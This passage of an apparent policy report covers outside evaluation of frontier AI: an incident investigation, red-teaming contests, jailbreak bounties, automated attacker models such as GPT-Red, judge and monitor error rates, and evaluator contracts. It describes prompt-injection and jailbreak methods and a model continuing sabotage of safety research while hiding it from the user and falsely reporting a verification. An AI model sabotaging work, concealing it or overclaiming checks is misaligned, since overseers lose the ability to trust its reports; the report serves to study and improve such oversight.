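The investigators respond that early access is valuable even on imperfect terms. No law required OpenAI to give them access. Without their investigation, the public would have had only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and might still believe that the agents were only trying to get the answers. If outsiders insist on terms that companies find too harsh, the next company may invite nobody. Some critics would have preferred METR to withdraw publicly once it became clear how much the scope excluded. That might have forced OpenAI to concede, but it could just as easily have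 ended the investigation.

This is a good defence of METR's decision to take part, but it does not establish independence, because outsiders still get in only when the company wants them. The report deserves a fair amount of trust on the seven questions it covers, especially where the investigators could check the data themselves. It is not evidence that OpenAI handled the incident properly, because the investigators never looked into that.

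### What a standing investigation body would change

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who see a gap in the law because the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents. The new body could demand documents and testimony, require companies to preserve records and bring in experts such as METR. It would open investigations only after clear triggers, and the law would protect some confidential information.

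A body like that would have changed the investigation's scope most. It could have asked why OpenAI let the tests continue after June 27, and it could have sought older evidence. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before July 6 and none of the messages that agents exchanged between June 26 and July 6. OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of the server it took offline on July 5, and investigators with a subpoena could have demanded its contents.

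The gain in speed would have been smaller. The METR team proposed a broader set of data on August 3 and received something close to it on August 15. OpenAI had said reconstructing everything would take substantial time, and a subpoena would not have made its engineers work faster. A duty to preserve records in an agreed format might have saved some of those 12 days.

Legal powers would not supply the investigators either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. If each one took three people six days on site, as this investigation did, investigating them all would take 792 person-days, not counting the time to write reports. The choice of triggers therefore matters a lot, because with a low threshold, the few people who can do this work would spend their time on minor cases.

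Congress already has some power to demand answers. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Interpreting such records still requires technical training. A bipartisan bill proposed in November would create a permanent cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

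In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and for failing to act on warnings. An AI board would need the same freedom to criticize the government. For example, if CAISI had tested a model before an incident, investigators might have to ask what CAISI missed, and they could hardly do that if the board were part of CAISI.

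However, a board that took 12 months would be explaining models that developers had already replaced. OpenAI released Astra eight days after the METR report came out. The board would need to publish a quick first account, much like METR's, and follow it with a fuller one.

Such a board also might not be able to make anyone act on its findings. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy could publicly call a House safety bill "watered-down" without risking the board's access to future crash investigations, but the NTSB can only recommend changes. WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) notes that the board has been asking since 2008 for aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of other aircraft nearby. The board said that this technology would have prevented the 2025 collision. Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety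 legislation* (2026) reports that the House and Senate were still negotiating over their rival bills in late July 2026.

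## Recruiting many testers and automating tests

A developer that needs more testing next week has no time to train new evaluators. It can look for people who already have the skills, or use AI models for part of the work. The five usual methods differ mainly in how much preparation they need. The times below are rough estimates based on recent cases.

| Method | How it starts | Time to first findings | Who takes part | Question it can answer |
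|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Scenarios, prizes and a website | Weeks, after long preparation | Almost anyone | How do many models compare under attack? |
| Pre-registered network | A call to people already signed up | Days | Testers with a record of success | Can skilled attackers beat these safeguards? |
| Structured probing | Invitations and a questionnaire | Days to weeks | Working specialists | Would the model really help someone in this field? |
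| Bounty | A published challenge and reward | Weeks, or less if already running | Approved applicants | Does this one flaw exist? |
| Automated red-teaming | An existing attacker model, pointed at a new target | Hours to days | A few engineers and reviewers | Do attacks of a known kind still work? |

### Open competitions

Open competitions reach the most people. The organizer lets almost anyone attack the models through a website, then scores the attempts.

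*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open to any adult living in the United States. In September and October 2024, 457 people enrolled to try to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and TV guide, each run by a different model. Around the same time, a Singapore government agency ran a challenge on cultural bias that covered nine countries and their languages. Open recruitment makes most sense for a question like that, because few developers have staff who could recognize a local stereotype in nine languages. The paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded, so it is hard to tell how productive these exercises were.

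Gray Swan has run much larger contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models, some of them not yet released. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attempt, not counting the cost of the platform, models and staff.

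Many of these attacks were prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model follow instructions that conflict with what its user or operator wants. Contestants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid the instructions in material the agent would read, and in 5.7% when they typed them into the chat.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, held in late 2025, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The contest lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The organizers hid the models' names so that contestants could not pick targets by reputation. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small team would struggle to produce a comparison like this.

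The total number of successes is less informative. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. But they removed only exact duplicates, so contestants could earn credit for the same trick again by changing a few words. One person contributed 63 near-identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

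Scoring errors can also inflate the total. In the first contest, AI judges scored the entries and human experts heard appeals. Contestants have reason to appeal only when a judge wrongly denies them credit, so successes credited by mistake can stay in the total.

A developer that plans to launch in ten days has no time for a month-long contest with hand-written scenarios, but adding its model to a contest that is already running is much quicker. Gray Swan did this with OpenAI's o3 in the first contest and GPT-5.1 in the second. Contestants will already have practised on other models by the time a new one is added, and the organizers of the first contest warn that this may have inflated o3's failure rate.

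Contests also leave behind attacks that testers can rerun on any new model. The organizers of the first contest kept 4,700 of them and tried them on 19 models. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Rerunning old attacks can quickly expose a weak model, but resisting them is poor evidence that a model is strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined two defences that had held fixed sets of known attacks to success rates as low as 1%. An automated attacker that could adapt to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time.

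### From contestants to a network

A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the second contest. Four of the five groups of attacks that worked most widely each came from a single person. A competition is therefore a good way to find people to call on in the next surge.

The organizers of the NIST pilot almost immediately chose testers from its 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a cybersecurity conference on October 24–26, 2024. The testers worked in two teams, attacking office software from four suppliers and looking for six categories of risk.

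Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises more than 15,000 red-teamers, with the top performers hand-picked for private tests. A customer can't tell from that figure how many of them are available next week. The contest in late 2025 drew 464 people.

OpenAI relies on firms that already know its rules and safeguards. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organizations started testing on June 3, 2026, and continued for more than a month. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI monitor that blocks harmful answers. A real attacker could not see that reasoning.

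A network of testers can start within days if its members have already signed agreements and passed any required vetting. But they may miss some weaknesses, because people who have attacked five versions of the same safeguards may keep looking where they found problems before.

### Specialists

In structured probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record in a survey how useful its answers would be.

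For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to work through biological scenarios of their own design, using a version of the model trained to answer any request. The experts gave separate scores for how much the model would help an expert like themselves and a novice. Setting this up requires only a panel, a questionnaire and access to the model. However, an expert can only guess what a novice would do with an answer, so the scores are weaker evidence than a trial with real novices.

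Specialist organizations with ready-made tests can also work fast. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday, October 26, and delivered preliminary findings that Friday (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every such request.

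SecureBio received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The version with full safeguards had refused the task all along, so SecureBio had found that a second line of defence was missing. The schedule worked because it left time for a fix and a retest, which UK AISI did not get with GPT-5.5.

Sometimes outsiders can review a developer's experiments instead of repeating them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to do this, so external reviewers examined the methods and results and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. This saved the reviewers computing power, but it still took several weeks, too long for a short evaluation window.

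### Bounties

A bounty pays whoever finds one defined flaw. OpenAI has used bounties to look for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to try to jailbreak ChatGPT Agent.

The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), took 22 days to go from opening applications (August 25) to starting tests (September 16). It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize.

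In July 2026, OpenAI made its bio bug bounty program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Earlier applicants did not have to reapply, and OpenAI can add future models to the program's scope. This should remove most of the three-week delay, at least for people OpenAI has already accepted.

A successful claim shows that a working prompt exists. An unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the organizer usually doesn't know how many hours people spent searching. OpenAI gave no results from the earlier rounds when it announced the permanent program, and participants sign a nondisclosure agreement.

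Paying only the first person to succeed also discourages effort. For an expert who sees a 2% chance of winning $50,000, the average payoff is $1,000, which pays for a day or two of work. Bounties are therefore best as a cheap supplement that runs all year. A developer that needs a known amount of searching done within days should pay people by the hour.

### How automated red-teaming works

In automated red-teaming, one AI model attacks another. The most detailed public account comes from Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, who trained an attacker model at OpenAI to find prompt injections. With some variation, the process goes like this:

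1. People choose a realistic task for the target, a goal for the attacker and the one place where the attacker may write. For example, the attacker may edit a single email and must get the target to reveal private data.
2. The attacker proposes a message.
3. Software inserts the message, and the target carries on with its task.
4. A judge scores the result. Ordinary code can check whether the target sent the data. When the outcome is a matter of degree, another AI model scores it against written criteria.
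5. The attacker sees the result and revises its message until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
6. People read a sample of the results to check that the judge scored them correctly.

The scoring has to check that each attack is valid, not only that it succeeds. An attacker rewarded only for success might edit something that no real attacker could reach, so Wallace and colleagues gave invalid attacks a score of zero. People also need to check the automated scores. When OpenAI reran the human-written attacks from Gray Swan's second contest on GPT-5.6, the software recorded one success, but a person who read the transcript found that it was a scoring error.

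GPT-Red improved by training against several defending models that were learning at the same time. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on one narrow type of attack. With several defenders, they learned to look for each one's weaknesses. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also got the AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

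An automated attacker can be run against a new model quickly once it is built, but building it is slow. OpenAI worked on weaker versions for six months before GPT-Red, which used about as much computing power as the final reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, but Gray Swan sells access to an attacker model trained on strategies from its contests, which is a more realistic option for an outside evaluator with little time.

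### Automated attackers compared with people

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) studied 1,674 users of a website that hosts hacking puzzles involving language models. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. When manual users succeeded, they were often about five times faster.

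The users chose their own methods, though, and people who can write attack software are probably better hackers to begin with. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. The study is good evidence that skilled people benefit from automation, but it does not show that automation can replace them.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans still routinely outperformed existing automated attacks. The more than 500 participants in their contest defeated the defences in every scenario.

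OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, broke GPT-5.1 with prompt injections in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's second contest, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison may not be entirely fair to the humans. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 only for the last part of the contest, so contestants had less time to learn its weaknesses. GPT-Red could also test draft attacks on GPT-5.1 and get detailed feedback from AI judges.

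Access to the target accounts for some of the advantage. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts first. People wrote the contest's scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would not consider.

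### How often AI judges are wrong

Few developers publish error rates for the AI tools they use to audit models, but OpenAI has published some for the tools it used to audit GPT-5.6 Sol. To predict how Sol would behave after release, OpenAI took the openings of real conversations with GPT-5.5 and had Sol continue them. An AI judge then labeled any misconduct.

OpenAI measured the method's accuracy by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way and comparing the results with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If a type of misconduct really occurred 10 times in 100,000 cases, an error of that size would put the estimate at about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase but not a 20% one. The figure covers only errors in the simulation, not those made by the judge. OpenAI notes that its judge for fabricated facts is less precise than the others, so a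 larger share of the cases it flags are false positives.

OpenAI also tested the monitors that screen for dangerous requests and answers while people use GPT-5.6. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases and 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity cases. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate alongside these detection rates, which are known as recall.

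Judges can disagree even on simple questions. Mulla and colleagues asked two AI models which sessions on the puzzle website were automated. One flagged 580 and the other 881, so they disagreed on at least 301. A flag from either judge was supposed to be enough to count a session as automated, which would give a total of at least 881, but the final count was 868.

### The checking burden

Suppose an automated test flags 10,000 transcripts, and 2% of them (200) contain a real failure. The other 9,800 are false alarms. An expert who needs 15 minutes per transcript would take 2,500 hours to read all 10,000.

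An AI judge can screen the transcripts first. If it has the 94.8% recall of OpenAI's biology monitor and wrongly keeps 5% of the false alarms (a rate assumed for this example), it sends the experts 190 real failures and 490 false alarms. The experts need 170 hours to read these 680 transcripts, and they never see the other ten real failures.

| Judge's recall | False alarms it keeps | Transcripts for experts | Expert hours | Real failures missed |
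|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | All | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 94.8% | 1% | 288 | 72 | 10 |
| 94.8% | 5% | 680 | 170 | 10 |
| 94.8% | 10% | 1,170 | 292 | 10 |
| 80.6% | 5% | 651 | 163 | 39 |

The judge cuts the reading by more than 90% in the 5% case, but the remaining 170 hours of work would still take five experts longer than SecureBio's whole window with GPT-6 Astra.

The false-alarm rate determines most of the workload. Raising it from 1% to 10% adds 220 hours, while lowering recall from 94.8% to 80.6% saves seven hours but leaves another 29 real failures undetected. Because lower recall reduces the workload, a team that looks only at workload could prefer a judge that misses more failures.

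Experts find fewer failures per hour when failures are rare. If only 0.2% of the flagged transcripts were real failures, experts using the same judge would still have 130 hours of reading but would find only 19 failures. Each would take almost seven hours to find, compared with a little under one hour in the original example.

All of this assumes that the team knows the judge's recall. To check it, experts have to read some of the 9,320 transcripts that the judge dismissed. Reading 300 of them takes 75 hours. If the experts find no real failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that the judge missed no more than about 90. To lower that limit to 20, they would have to read about 1,300 transcripts and find no failures. That would take 325 hours, nearly twice the time needed for the transcripts the judge passed on to them. Even if the judge missed only ten real failures, there is a 78%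 chance that a sample of this size would contain at least one.

Grouping similar transcripts helps more than reading faster. Experts who received the 63 near-identical attacks from Gray Swan's second contest as one group could read a few closely and skim the rest.

### Does automation remove the shortage?

The best test of automated red-teaming so far was on GPT-5.6. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks. A cluster of 10,000 chips could run that search in about three days. With the best jailbreak OpenAI found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

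UK AISI then found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks it received, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

This comparison between people and machines is imperfect because UK AISI knew the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, could see how the safeguards labeled each attempt, and may have automated some of its work. Still, expert testers kept finding serious flaws quickly, which suggests that automated searching had not made them unnecessary.

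Automation has taken over a lot of repetitive work. For example, OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier periods, which lets human testers concentrate on attacks that nobody has tried. But people still have to write the scenarios and check the automated judges, and that work grows as automated tests produce more results. Although automation lets each expert do more, the number of experts still limits how many trustworthy evaluations anyone can finish.

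Automated testing may also widen the gap between developers and outsiders, since few non-profits could afford to train anything like GPT-Red. An outside auditor's best tool may be a model made by the company under audit, as it was for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Such a model might protect its maker or sabotage the audit. UK AISI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case when Sol started from scratch. When Sol was placed partway through work that already involved sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it mentioned the sabotage in its private reasoning but not in its messages to the user. Sol sometimes recognized that it was in a test, so the low rates are only mildly reassuring.

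Ordinary carelessness and overclaiming are probably a bigger problem. In one internal case, Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. An auditor who asks such a model to check 10,000 transcripts could get a confident summary of checks the model never made.

The auditor's judge may also miss the same kinds of failures as the model it is judging. Suppose an auditor uses two judges, each with 94.8% recall, and keeps every transcript that either one flags. Together they will miss fewer than one of the 200 real failures in the example if their errors are unrelated, but ten if they miss exactly the same failures. The second judge is well worth its extra false alarms if the errors are unrelated. If the judges are two versions of one company's model, though, their errors are likely to be closer to identical.

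An auditor could instead run another developer's open-weight model on the audited company's computers. This would keep the transcripts within the company, though the open-weight model might be a weaker judge.

The auditor can test any judge model with little work by planting known failures among the transcripts. If the judge flags 95 of 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on similar cases is 89% to 98%. The auditor should write these cases without help from the judge or the company, and make them as hard to spot as real failures.

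## Contracts, funding and independence

An auditor who uses the audited company's own models to do the audit depends on that company for tools. Nearly all external evaluators also depend on developers for access, and many depend on them for money. The contract determines how soon the evaluator can start, what it may examine and how much the public gets to read.

### Five kinds of arrangement

A one-off engagement covers a single job, such as the investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Under a standing agreement, the developer and evaluator sign the terms in advance so that testing can begin without new negotiation. Under a retainer, the developer also pays the evaluator to keep staff available. In unpaid testing, the developer provides free use of its models and someone else pays the evaluator's staff. In embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer.

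These categories overlap. METR, for example, takes no fee whether a job lasts days or months. Developers publish few of their contracts, so the starting times in the table are estimates and the other entries describe typical terms.

| Arrangement | Time to start | Who pays | Scope | Publication and redaction | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off engagement | Days to weeks | Usually the developer | One model or question | Negotiated under time pressure | Negotiated under time pressure |
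| Standing agreement | Days | The developer, per job | Agreed types of test on any covered model | Settled in advance | Settled in advance |
| Retainer | A day or two | The developer, even when it needs no tests | Whatever fits the reserved time | Settled in advance | Settled in advance |
| Unpaid testing | Days to weeks, if the developer agrees | Donors or governments | What the evaluator offers and the developer accepts | Evaluator writes freely, developer may cut confidential facts | Hard for a small non-profit to carry |
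| Embedded evaluation | Probably months at first, then almost none | The developer or the evaluator's donors | Training, decisions and conduct as well as models | No common standard | No common standard |

Embedded evaluation is the newest arrangement, and Anthropic says many of its details are "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

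Negotiating an agreement can take as long as the work it covers. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR eight days after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, longer than the investigators later spent on site. It is not publicly known how much of those eight days went to negotiating the terms.

A retainer allows the fastest start but is expensive. If a team of three evaluators costs $1,500 per person per day, retaining it for a year of 240 working days costs $1.08 million. A developer that needs two 20-day evaluations a year uses only 120 of the 720 person-days it pays for, so each person-day of evaluation costs $9,000. The team can spend the rest of the year building tests, which makes the price easier to justify.

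Four developers with the same needs could share the team and cut the cost to $2,250 per useful day. But each would use it a sixth of the time. If their requests came at random, a developer with an emergency would have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the other three already testing. The real figure is probably higher, because rival developers tend to launch models close together.

Unpaid testing costs the developer little but gives the evaluator few rights. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's description of its early work as "informal", with some non-public access and free computing but no formal commitments. An evaluator in that position can start as soon as the developer agrees, but has no right to be given access again.

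One liability risk is that a tester who attacks a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use, or even the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* presents a 2024 open letter in which researchers asked AI companies to give good-faith testers legal and technical protection. A contract can give an invited evaluator that protection immediately, but it does not protect someone who finds a flaw uninvited.

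Tests can also harm third parties. Anthropic's models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. If a model breaks into a company's systems, that company might sue the developer, the firm that built the test or both. Few non-profit evaluators could cover the losses. A developer in a hurry should probably carry this risk itself, unless the evaluator was reckless, and should check the network settings before the test begins.

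### Clauses to settle before an emergency

An evaluator with ten calendar days' notice of a release has about seven working days, and a five-day argument over publication rights would leave two for testing. To start within days, the two sides need to have agreed on the following:

- **Access.** The contract should list the versions of the model that the evaluator will get, including any without safeguards, and state whether the evaluator can read the model's reasoning. It should also give the developer a deadline for repairing faults on its side.
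- **The clock.** If usable access comes late, the deadline should move by the same amount. SecureBio had no such protection in practice when its five days with GPT-6 Astra became four.
- **Confidentiality.** An evaluator with a finished policy can attach it to the contract. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.
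- **Publication and redaction.** The developer needs a short deadline for comments and a defined list of what it may cut. The evaluator needs the right to tell readers that the developer made cuts and whether any conclusion depended on them.
- **Payment.** Any fee should be fixed in advance and due whatever the findings, even if the developer cancels the release.
- **Liability.** The contract should authorize the attacks, cap what the evaluator can owe and assign the risk of damage to outsiders.
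- **Conversations with staff.** Employees need written permission to answer the evaluator's questions, and protection from punishment for doing so.

Staff need clear permission to speak openly with outside evaluators before the first interview. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees in the fall of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even an evaluator who may interview anyone will learn little if staff think they could be fired for an honest answer.

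The two sides can specify the model, the exact tests and the staff in a one-page order under the main contract on the day testing is needed. Security checks on the evaluators have to start earlier because they take longer than most negotiations.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Researchers had recently left Anthropic and spoken publicly about threats to human existence.

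One of three steps Amodei proposed was for every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would offer similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight.

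Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work of evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Its staff would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and releases them, and talk directly to employees.

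That is much more than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI, and it would probably be enough to audit how Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. That wording is weaker than a commitment, and it is unclear how much of Anthropic's share would be fees to Accenture. The combined sum is still very large for this field. Spread evenly, it comes to $400 million a year, which would pay for 800 evaluators if each cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which it considered enough for a range of ambitious projects.

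Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic defended this by citing the "importance and urgency of this work", but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, in its Advanced AI Framework. Until such a system exists, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

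In its announcement, Anthropic left the most important terms open, acknowledging that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. The company expects them to report incidents and inform the public. But without a rule on whom to tell and when, an evaluator that discovered a missed safety commitment a week before a launch might have to ask Anthropic's managers for permission to disclose it, which would make its job much like internal consulting.

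Anthropic kept responsibility for the safety of its models, so it cannot blame Accenture for a failure that Accenture missed. Their agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

### Who has started work

Companies have promised embedded evaluators before naming them. On September 18, Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators "in the coming weeks". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic was talking to METR and other non-profits about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves. In October, OpenAI told critics that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors it did not name, and that it would give details within weeks.

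Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed a voluntary document at the White House in late September. According to NPR, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could meet that pledge with one short engagement a year, so it is much weaker than Amodei's.

METR has been doing similar work without waiting for the new programs. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR published their results, including new vulnerabilities, on October 22. METR had earlier done the same kind of testing at Anthropic. It also spent 11 weeks in the fall assessing Anthropic's research. Anthropic describes that assessment as separate from its commitment to embedded evaluators, but the assessment is the best public evidence so far of what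 outsiders can learn with deep access.

### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR relies on donations. Its website lists supporters including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. It also receives some public money from UK AISI and from the European AI Office, which pays it a small amount for technical help. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of leading developers or at their direction.

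METR does accept free use of models, and it has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". The free credits are probably a smaller problem than the need for access to unreleased models, which donors cannot buy. Donors could have covered the roughly $400,000 that METR's team spent investigating the Hugging Face attack, which is less than 1% of the $71 million that METR had recently raised.

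The other ties that METR disclosed, both to NPR's readers and to its own, are personal. METR shares a research center with some staff of AI laboratories, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts in a field this small will usually have met.

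David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule against donations from developers' employees addresses part of this concern. But a donor who owned shares in a developer without working there could still gain from a lenient report, and METR's funding statement offers only disclosure as a remedy.

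METR appears willing to criticize AI developers in its published work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk that AI might speed up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before.

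### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's staff worked on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed Anthropic employees and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as the company's forecasts for future models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

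This is based mainly on Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that using AI in research probably caused most of the speed-up in October 2026. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it learned more.

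Staff surveys played a smaller part. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so METR's May criticism of such surveys looks justified.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it. Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR could only provide a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

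Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the cuts also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

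That reason is plausible, but it would also justify withholding almost any fact that Anthropic preferred to keep from competitors, and readers cannot tell which details are dangerous and which are only commercially valuable. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

Earlier cuts mattered less. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI had it remove details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR said none of this affected the conclusions. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR could still state that the companies had removed nothing important beyond what it marked in the text.

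The November assessment went deeper, but readers can verify less of it. This will probably happen again with embedded evaluators, since the facts only an insider can see are often the ones a company most wants to protect. When readers see less of the evidence, they need to trust the evaluator more.

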